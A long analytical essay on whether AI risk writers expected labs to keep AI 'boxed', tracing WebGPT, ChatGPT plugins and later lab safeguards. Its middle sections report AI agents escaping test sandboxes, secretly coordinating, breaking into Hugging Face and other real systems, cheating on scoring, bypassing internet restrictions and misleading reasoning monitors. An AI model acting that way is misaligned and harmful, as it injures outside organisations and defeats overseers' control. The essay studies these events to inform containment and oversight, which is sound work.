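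In the same post, Grace lists questions that readers might want to investigate, including how much pressure there is likely to be to develop AI that nobody controls. So in 2014, a researcher who took the risk seriously still considered this an open question. The political scientist who complained in the comments that everyone was writing "we" had a firmer opinion. He expected hostile states to hire technical talent, and pointed out that even within one country, several security agencies compete for funding and prestige and keep secrets from one another.

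Barrat complained of insufficient safeguards. His publisher's description of the book focuses on money, with corporations and governments "pouring billions" into human-level AI. The description is only weak evidence of what Barrat himself argued, but it suggests that someone browsing in a bookshop would have thought the industry reckless.

In Tegmark's story, the Omegas build Prometheus because they fear that someone less idealistic will do it first, and he compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. Bostrom also uses the Manhattan Project to show that fear of a rival is enough to start a race. Tegmark doesn't say who the Omegas' rival might be or make clear whether they know.

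But the Omegas stay careful with the box despite their fear of a rival and the prospect of profit. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on computing for small online jobs, and they can reinvest the money every eight hours. When those jobs run out, they estimate that a single computer game might bring in $250 million in a week, but they give up games rather than risk letting the AI escape.

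In Tegmark's story, the Omegas turn down a lucrative product because it would connect their AI to the outside world. This is the best evidence in any of the books that an author imagined developers putting confinement before profit. A reader who knew only this story might well expect a laboratory to do the same, but the Omegas are unusually idealistic and have another way to make a fortune. A company whose main product is the AI itself would find it much harder to keep the AI boxed.

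Russell hoped that developers might settle for oracles, which would still be worth trillions of dollars. That hope is sensible for a single developer, but it leaves out competition. If a rival sells an agent that does the work itself, customers may prefer it to an oracle that only answers questions, and the trillions would then go to the rival. Ord expected some developers to give very little attention to ethical constraints, and a single such developer could start the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

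### How specific were the warnings?

The writers foresaw that people in a hurry would neglect precautions, and they sometimes specified which people and which precautions. But in none of these passages do they predict that companies will connect their models to the internet for profit, so it would be wrong to answer the retort by claiming that the books predicted ChatGPT's plugins.

A vague warning is also easier to get right. Almost any industry will contain someone who cuts corners, so "projects may skimp" could hardly have been wrong. Bostrom's claim that there would probably be at least a mild race could more easily have been wrong, because AI development might have remained an academic field with little money or become a single government project. Vinge's 1993 prediction that competition would favour machines without strict safety rules could have been wrong more easily still.

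Bostrom came closer to predicting a different item on Tegmark's 2023 list of don'ts, teaching powerful AI to write code. In 2014 he wrote that people would have good reason to want a general intelligence, since it could profitably do an enormous range of tasks, and that automating software development in particular would have "enormous practical advantages" (p. 151). He added that this ability could also be dangerous, because it could let an AI rapidly improve itself.

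Bostrom could have made the same argument about internet access. In chapter 10, he judges that the speed and convenience of letting a superintelligence act directly are hardly worth the loss of a stronger box (p. 148). In chapter 14, he explains why competitors take risks that aren't worth taking. Together, these points suggest that some developer would give up the stronger box for speed and convenience, fearing that another would do so first, but he doesn't draw this conclusion in either chapter.

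## What have AI companies done since 2021?

AI companies have connected their products to the internet but have kept, or tried to keep, many of their tests offline. The expectation that laboratories would box their AI could therefore be correct for the computers on which OpenAI tests its next model, but not for ChatGPT. The companies have also written rules for when to stop, which they have sometimes followed and sometimes loosened.

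### Products that browse and act

OpenAI connected a language model to the live web more than a year before it launched plugins. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that answers questions using a text-only browser. The model can issue only a few commands, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer with references. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser.

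OpenAI could have kept the model offline. Earlier systems looked up answers in a fixed collection of documents, much like the stored snapshot of the internet that Bostrom suggested for an oracle. Nakano and colleagues chose a live search engine because it was already very powerful and covered many up-to-date documents. They also wanted references, so that people could check whether an answer was true.

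"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" includes a short section on the risks of giving a model web access during training as well as afterwards. If the model could also fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if nobody taught it to do this, it could do so by chance during training, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, would probably make it do so more often. The paper rates the risk from WebGPT itself as very low, because the model could only send searches and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to get round those limits.

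Nakano and colleagues connected their model to the web because it was weak, but they thought the risks could be much more serious for much more capable models, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They write that the "burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access, even during training, should rise as models improve, and they suggest tripwire tests to catch bad behaviour early. By 2021, some people who worried about AI risk were helping to put a language model online. Nakano and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, both known for their work on AI risk, for suggesting the project, and Carl Shulman, who wrote the model of an AI race with Armstrong and Bostrom, for his feedback.

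Microsoft gave the public a chatbot with web access in February 2023, when it launched its new Bing. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) said that plugins brought ChatGPT level with Bing, which already ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Plugins therefore look like a response to competition, though Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor, and OpenAI doesn't give competition as a reason.

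OpenAI's launch post justifies plugins mostly by demand. Users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out, and outside developers were already trying similar ideas. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called plugins "a heavily requested feature" and also "very experimental". OpenAI added that a gradual launch would let it study the safety problems in real use, and it hoped that a model that could do research in the open would help people supervise AI. Companies put their most presentable reasons in launch posts, so this is weak evidence of why OpenAI launched plugins, but it is good evidence that the company saw a commercial case for connecting ChatGPT to outside services.

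The browsing plugin kept WebGPT's main limit, since it couldn't submit forms. It also ran separately from OpenAI's other systems and showed users which sites it had visited. In December 2021, OpenAI's researchers had called web access safe partly because the model could only search and read online. But fifteen months later, in the same launch as the browsing plugin, OpenAI was starting to offer subscribers plugins from twelve other companies, including Instacart and Expedia. Through these, ChatGPT could act for users who asked it to.

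Early press criticism was about wrong answers rather than an AI acting on its own. TechCrunch called a chatbot with web access "a risky prospect" because WebGPT had sometimes quoted unreliable sources and had an incentive to cherry-pick.

In 2025 and 2026, companies were selling agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and may browse the web, run code and use people's accounts. An agent that could only read would be of little use for such tasks, so the companies have put more of their effort into checking what agents do. Anthropic says that an automatic check in products such as Claude Code, its agent for programmers, can block actions that look dangerous. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its own products. Anthropic has also begun to preview a standard that lets agents operate physical devices in laboratories and factories, whereas Bostrom's physical containment started with not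 giving the AI any robotic arms.

### Sandboxes in tests and training

Companies contain a new model more strictly when they test its ability to hack. To find the most it can do, they switch off some of the product's safeguards. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges, this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests are meant to run offline. OpenAI also runs its models' actions in sandboxes and turns off internet access for some tasks.

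Even so, few of these sandboxes were completely sealed. OpenAI faced the familiar trade-off between containing an AI tightly and keeping it useful. It said that some of its research tasks required browsing and others required installing software, so it allowed both under controls that varied by task.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of such a sandbox during a hacking test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

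OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a run of the same hacking test. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, closed the routes they had found and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

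Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Bostrom had warned that a tripwire is useless if managers just switch the system back on. OpenAI came close to doing this, but it made repairs before switching the system back on. It also says the leaders who dealt with the July alert had not understood how much the agents were communicating, which suggests poor internal communication at least as much as impatience.

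The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Some of the 198 may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for answers online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to take part.

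OpenAI also found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. Nakano and colleagues had warned in 2021 that reward would probably strengthen a trick the model found by chance. They had also asked for more proof of safety as models improved, even during training. By 2026 the models were far more capable, but OpenAI was not running its best monitoring on this test.

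The public product had better protection than the test did. OpenAI used monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on this test. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI made both measurements after the event, knowing what to look for, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. Still, they suggest that the company relied too much on the sandbox.

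METR's report is the main outside check on this account. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts. This was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, although a company has little reason to invent a story that makes it look careless.

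### Boxes that were already open

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found six in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic says the models didn't have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left it online. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access.

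Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is a low rate, but a company carries out a great many runs. The search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations it reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' values. Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated, so the company concluded that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

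This new judgement draws partly on experiments with Claude Mythos 5, whose malicious software had ended up running on 15 real systems. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript after changing what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

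Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens did well, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Such a monitor does part of a gatekeeper's job, so a boxed AI that could mislead it would not need to deceive a person. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to evade oversight, so the reasoning apparently misled the monitors unintentionally.

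On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in the institute's tests. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%). The model had been given internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so this was not a failure of containment. The results show how the model behaves when it has a connection, but they don't measure how well laboratories confine their systems.

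OpenAI had another confinement failure after it had tightened its controls and made isolation a priority for two months. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The incident did much less damage than the July breach.

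The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. Some agents broke out of test environments, but others faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so the total is not a count of containment failures.

The companies responded to these failures by building stricter boxes. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default, except for a connection to the model itself, and to check this before every test. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI says it is designing its networks so that breaking into one part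 does not by itself give access to the internet.

Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts instead of telling the model that it has no access. If someone has misconfigured the sandbox, the claim that the model has no access is false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The instruction not to access the internet still makes sense in that case.

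In 2026, AI companies were therefore trying harder to box some of their most dangerous tests. But some tests still need internet access, which Anthropic allows if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

### Rules for stopping

OpenAI now has something close to Bostrom's tripwires for its most capable models. If its monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

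The time limit makes stopping the default. In June, the staff on call could let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that nothing was wrong to keep it running. It is too early to know how the rule will work when false alarms are frequent and each pause delays an expensive training run.

Company safety policies contain a slower kind of tripwire. The company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or stop. The company has to take these steps itself, so this kind of tripwire works only if the company keeps its word.

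In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is much like the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, in which the strongest team can take only as much precaution as its lead over the next team allows.

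But Anthropic has paused parts of its work since then. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. After the July incidents it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company said the pause gave it time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

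These measures must have cost Anthropic money, and nobody outside the company forced it to take them. But they were narrower than the pledge it had dropped, since much of its development continued throughout.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many Astra experiments paused until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays" and was also a response to the Hugging Face breach.

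OpenAI then confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but still began releasing it on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It restricted the release because Astra had crossed that threshold. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

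The framework arguably worked properly, since the threshold concerned hacking and OpenAI restricted hacking. But refusing requests mainly protects against users who ask for an attack, and in July nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. To prevent attacks that nobody requested, OpenAI relies on the model not attempting them and on monitors that watch what it does.

Outside observers disagreed about how much the August pause meant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who considered the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period. Axios added that nothing guarantees they will take enough time, and that market pressure will partly determine whether they do.

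OpenAI had also disclosed, on 20 July, that it had paused internal access to an unreleased model that could work on a task for a long time, after seeing failures that its usual tests had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests.

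In late September OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the training run of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

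Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI did so because in tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case so far of a company giving up a planned product because of how the model behaved. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a new flagship to offer, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt it less than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have.

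Each company made these decisions for itself and can reverse them. Anthropic seems to think voluntary decisions are not enough. On 31 August, it called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace "as soon as possible", so that a company that slows down does not fall behind.

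## What is the strongest version of the complaint?

The complaint against AI risk writers is harder to answer if it doesn't depend on a quotation in which one of them predicts that AI will be boxed. A critic could say that they prepared their readers for the wrong thing, that they gave companies an excuse not to use boxes, or that anyone so wrong about how laboratories would behave is probably wrong about AI too. A critic could even argue that connecting AI to the internet early was a good idea.

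### Stories about one secret machine

Barrat and Tegmark both begin with a small group guarding one very powerful machine. Companies instead sold much weaker systems to millions of people, connected them to the internet early and kept improving them in public.

The strongest version of the complaint comes from Lukas Gloor, who is himself worried about AI. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024), he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had highlighted the course events seemed to be taking. In his account, companies release increasingly helpful tools for profit and connect them to the internet. People discuss whether later versions will be dangerous, and groups concerned about safety set up tests. But it is hard to build the political mechanisms that would turn an alarm at one laboratory into a general slowdown, with new models "air-gapped" (physically cut off from networks)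 instead of released by default.

Gloor thinks that if people had seen this coming, they could have started earlier on a shared system of tests, tied to a slowdown across the industry or the world. In 2026 there was still no such system, and companies decided for themselves when to stop.

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that something like this had always been one of his default scenarios. He quoted a survey that he and Yampolskiy published in 2015. They argued that businesses would keep automating work with increasingly capable AI to save money, and that this might eventually produce AI with general abilities. They also wrote that "Oracles are likely to be released", because owners would be tempted to turn a machine that answers questions into one that acts. In finance, for example, a trading program that waits for a person to approve each decision will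 lose to a faster one. They saw armed forces moving the same way, from weapons that need a human order before each attack to ones that a human only supervises.

This forecast is the opposite of the one in the retort. Eight years before ChatGPT's plugins, two AI risk writers said in print that competition would probably lead people to let AI out of the box. But they were thinking more of traders and armies than of a public chatbot, and Sotala concedes that his scenario lacked some key details, such as companies' habit of releasing general-purpose models. Gloor is right that few people, if any, had described the whole sequence, but at least these two writers expected the pursuit of profit to defeat confinement.

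Sotala also pointed to a chapter he published in 2018. Its diagram shows escaping from a box as only one way for an AI to get loose, and as irrelevant if somebody releases the AI anyway. Another reader joked that it was Sotala's fault for hiding this in chapter 22 of a book. There is some truth in that, because two of the popular books describe a guarded machine in their opening pages, while the duller and more accurate forecast appeared in a survey and a late chapter that few people read.

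Gloor thinks it would be asking a lot to expect anyone to foresee this scenario before GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019. He thinks it became foreseeable at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which followed in 2020. By that standard, Barrat, Bostrom and Tegmark have a good excuse. Russell and Ord published in 2019 and 2020, so their excuse is only slightly weaker.

The stories also reflect a disagreement about speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to unimaginable superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, one of the people who had suggested WebGPT to OpenAI, expected something more like industrialisation, which changed the world over decades without any single moment when it happened. A box in a secret laboratory is a natural setting for Yudkowsky's view,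 because if a machine became superintelligent over a weekend, nobody would have time to turn it into a product first. If Christiano is right, there may never be a day when somebody has to decide whether to open the box. One commenter on Gloor's post had read Christiano's account several times and thought it fairly likely, but had missed this consequence because they had never worked out how the world would get there from 2021.

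Some people still defend the older picture. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a different and far more powerful kind of AI will emerge suddenly, in one place, into a world that isn't ready for it. If so, the chatbots of 2023 don't refute Barrat's or Tegmark's story, because they are a different kind of AI. But even on this view, the stories leave out the years before the more powerful AI arrives, when people have to prepare for it. Gloor's complaint is largely fair as a criticism of what the best-known stories prepared readers for.

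### Did the arguments against boxes do harm?

When OpenAI announced plugins, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mocked the company's precautions in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023). One of his readers thought AI risk writers were partly to blame. In the reader's joking account, Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill everyone, techno-optimists suggest putting it in a box, and he persuades them that this won't work. Twenty years later, the techno-optimists conclude that they needn't bother with a box, and the people worried about safety are astonished.

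This reader agrees with Yudkowsky about boxes, but finds it strange to protest when companies ignore advice that nobody urged them to follow. The reader thinks a strong campaign for boxing might have delayed Microsoft's new Bing and ChatGPT's plugins by a year or two, or prevented them entirely, but admits that we can't know.

Another commenter said he had proposed training an AI on data that contained nothing about people or computers, testing it in a sandbox, and selling the art and games it made after checking them for hidden dangers. The AI would earn less than a model with internet access, but researchers could study it fairly safely. He recalled people worried about AI telling him that the plan might gain a little time but wouldn't work for the most superhuman AI, so it was better not to try. A few months later, he said, the same people found it reasonable compared with what companies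 were doing.

In another discussion on the same forum, someone compared boxing an AI to playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Without its queen, he wrote, it would beat him a hundred times in a row, but if it gave up its rooks as well, he could usually win. Similarly, a superintelligence might be impossible to contain on equal terms but have trouble with a large enough handicap. In one reply, a commenter said that after Yudkowsky's games the community mostly stopped talking about boxes, and that nobody was pressing the laboratories to use them. In another, a commenter who favoured keeping AI off the internet disputed this, accepting that most people thought a box wouldn't hold for long as AI improved, but saying they had never agreed that it was useless for gaining a few months or years.

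These are recollections by people with opinions to defend. Jacob Hilton, one of the lead researchers on WebGPT, gave better evidence for the complaint when he responded to the worry that such work would let AI "out of the box". He answered that as AI improves, it needs less and less access to the outside world to do harm. Only heavy restrictions would therefore make it much safer, and he thought these would hinder researchers more than they could easily justify. Hilton used this point to argue against having a box, whereas Bostrom had used a similar observation about how little access a superintelligence needs to argue against relying on one.

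Christiano defended the project in similar terms. He thought an AI clever enough to be dangerous online would very likely be dangerous offline too, and that developers would do better to give a slightly less intelligent model more freedom to act. He had told the WebGPT team early on that he saw no significant risk. He also believed the work probably wouldn't have gone ahead if anyone had made a more convincing case that it was harmful, so pressure might have worked, at least on this team.

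The complaint is partly right, because some people who took AI risk seriously used the weakness of boxes to justify connecting a model to the web. That doesn't show they got the idea from Yudkowsky or the books. Christiano's main reason was that he considered greater intelligence a much bigger danger than internet access.

The writers had not advised anyone to go without a box, either. Bostrom wanted boxes as an auxiliary safeguard, and Russell would have asked developers to build oracles first. *The AGI containment problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) set out what a container for testing dangerous AI would need. A box that will eventually fail can still be worth having, because even one year of containment is very valuable if somebody uses the year well.

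Still, the writers could have done more to guard against that mistake. Bostrom called confinement icing on the cake, which gave people little reason to campaign for it, and most of what the writers said about boxes was about how an AI would get out. It's unclear how much a campaign would have achieved. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post called the neglect of boxing the largest failure of people working on AI safety, but added that OpenAI and other companies would probably have resisted. But WebGPT was a research prototype, which a company can abandon much more easily than a popular product like ChatGPT.

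### Does a mistake about laboratories discredit the rest?

The retort matters mainly because it suggests that writers who misjudged laboratories have probably misjudged superintelligence too.

The complaint has some merit, because one failed forecast should lower a reader's trust in the writer's other claims, though not by much. Suppose a reader thinks a writer is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 80% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Before any results come in, the reader should give the writer's next claim a 65% chance of being right. After one failed forecast, the chance that the writer is a good forecaster falls from 50% to about 29%, and the chance that the next claim is right falls to about 59%.

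The effect should be smaller still if the two claims have little to do with each other. Predicting how managers will respond to a competitor is a different skill from working out what a very intelligent machine would do to reach its goals. The effect should be larger if both claims come from the same bad habit, such as reasoning about ideally rational agents, which might lead a writer to misjudge both laboratories and machines. But all this assumes that the writers made the failed forecast, and Sotala and Yampolskiy, at least, made the opposite one.

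Others draw the opposite conclusion, that companies have strengthened the case for AI risk by not boxing their systems. They reason that a superintelligence that would be dangerous even in a box must be more dangerous without one. Gloor takes roughly this view when he says that foreseeing what happened would have made the case seem "slightly more robust".

It helps to separate two probabilities. Let d be the chance that an AI would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and q the chance that nothing would stop it. Then

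risk = d × q.

Removing the box raises q. If d is 10% and q rises from 50% to 90%, the risk goes from 5% to 9%, which is alarming. If d is one in a million, the same carelessness raises the risk from one in two million to slightly less than one in a million, and hardly anyone would worry. If d is zero, what the companies do makes no difference to the risk.

So the argument works only for someone who already thinks the systems are dangerous. Developers' conduct tells us something about the developers, but it doesn't settle whether the systems are dangerous. Their willingness to connect their models is weak evidence that d is low. They presumably know the models well, but they also profit from connecting them, and the evidence covers only the models they have connected so far.

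Mowshowitz saw this in 2023, pointing out that if GPT-4 were dangerous when connected to everything, the damage was already done, because outside programmers could connect it themselves through OpenAI's API. He thought plugins added some risk by making this easier for ordinary users and by encouraging bad habits. He later learned that OpenAI had also trained the model to use plugins, which outsiders could not easily have done. But he thought the launch mainly showed how much the people involved valued safety. In terms of the formula, this is a reason to expect a high q for later, more capable systems, but it doesn't change d.

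Christiano's defence of WebGPT exposes another gap in the argument. If the AI stays the same, removing its box can only increase the risk. But boxing makes an AI less useful, and a developer might compensate by building a more intelligent one. Suppose a boxed, more intelligent model has a d of 20% and a q of 50%, while a connected, less intelligent one has a d of 10% and a q of 90%. The boxed model is then slightly riskier, at 10% against 9%. These numbers are invented, and with others the boxed model would be much safer. They show only that carelessness about boxes doesn't necessarily increase the overall danger.

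The 2026 breaches are more useful here than the 2023 launch because they are evidence about the models as well as the companies. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but nobody had asked for it, and it should raise anyone's estimate of what such systems will do when nothing stops them.

### Learning while the stakes are low

The most interesting complaint is that AI risk writers gave bad advice. On this view, if companies had kept their models offline until they were sure of them, everyone would have learned less, and the first AI connected to the internet would have been much more powerful.

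A month before it launched plugins, OpenAI argued for gradual deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company says it wants to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from operating them in the real world. It expects AI to speed up progress greatly and thinks people will cope better if they can adjust in stages. Gradual deployment gives the public and governments time to see the benefits and problems, adapt the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". On this view, connecting ChatGPT to plugins early was partly a safety measure.

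The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now regards its 2019 decision to withhold the full GPT-2 as "outsized caution", which it blames on having thought of advanced AI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disagrees and says that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already gradual deployment. If he is right, gradual deployment includes holding a model back while people study a smaller version, and OpenAI can't use it as an argument against caution.

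Christiano thought that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat for reward, the example would be very informative and do almost no harm. His main critic in that debate agreed in general that finding risky behaviour early was useful, but wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement from OpenAI that this kind of research should soon stop. The critic thought WebGPT came with neither.

Readers of *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* argued over the same question. One said that if companies were going to build these models anyway, "I would rather they break now while stakes are low." Another asked how long the stakes would stay low. Within a year, that reader had gone from expecting AGI in 10 to 15 years to having no idea when it would arrive. Others doubted that the public would learn the right lesson, since people might get so used to privacy breaches, ransomware and minor manipulation that they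 underestimated anything worse. One reader thought a bad experience might not restrain OpenAI, because the company already knew as much as the public was likely to learn and was going ahead regardless.

Another objection was that AI might damage people's ability to learn from the harm it does. One commenter wrote that a child may learn caution from a sword, but not from a sword coated in lead, which harms the brain. He argued that people eventually learned not to use nuclear weapons because the weapons left their judgement intact, whereas propaganda and addictive products impair it. He expected more developed language models to impair judgement as propaganda does.

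How long the stakes stay low depends partly on what an AI can do without a body. One commenter on Gloor's post predicted that software slightly more intelligent than people would be fairly safe at first, because we could unplug it and it would need us to maintain its hardware. The commenter expected this to leave at least a few years for extensive experiments before capable robots became common. Others replied that an AI could pay or persuade people to act for it, hide from monitoring while it gathered money, or interfere with the training of its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no robots, but they came nowhere near taking control of anything that people couldn't switch off.

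For a few years the record favoured OpenAI. The earliest break-in of this kind that Anthropic has disclosed happened in January 2026, nearly three years after the launch of plugins. At an average rate of one such incident a year, there would have been only about a 6% chance of going that long without one. So if there really were none earlier, the connected models of those years were probably quite safe in this respect, and anyone who expected disaster as soon as a chatbot could browse the web was wrong.

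But some of the calm may have been ignorance, since two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. OpenAI could also infer little about the models of 2026 from a low rate of incidents with the models of 2023, because the newer models could work for much longer and were far better at hacking. Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn is a warning against this kind of extrapolation, although nothing suggests that the agents of 2026 had been behaving well in order to win trust.

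The breaches are also evidence that OpenAI had learned something from gradual deployment, since it protected its products better than the test the agents escaped from. But it hadn't applied enough of what it learned to its own tests. Learning from small failures also works only if somebody acts on them, and despite earlier warnings, OpenAI acted decisively only after its agents had attacked someone else.

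A supporter of gradual deployment can fairly answer that the method still worked here, because the damage was limited and the companies tightened their controls afterwards. If they had kept every model offline until 2026, they might have discovered the same tendencies later, in a stronger model. This answer holds as long as each failure is small enough to survive and there is time to learn from it before the next model arrives.

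That time may be getting shorter. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record high in mid-August, around when the company was pausing some of its training, and that agents now do much of the troubleshooting for several teams. People still decide whether to pause or deploy a system, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help at least once. But OpenAI no longer seems to think that learning by deployment will be enough. Its *Built for broad benefit* says the world should be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work can keep up.
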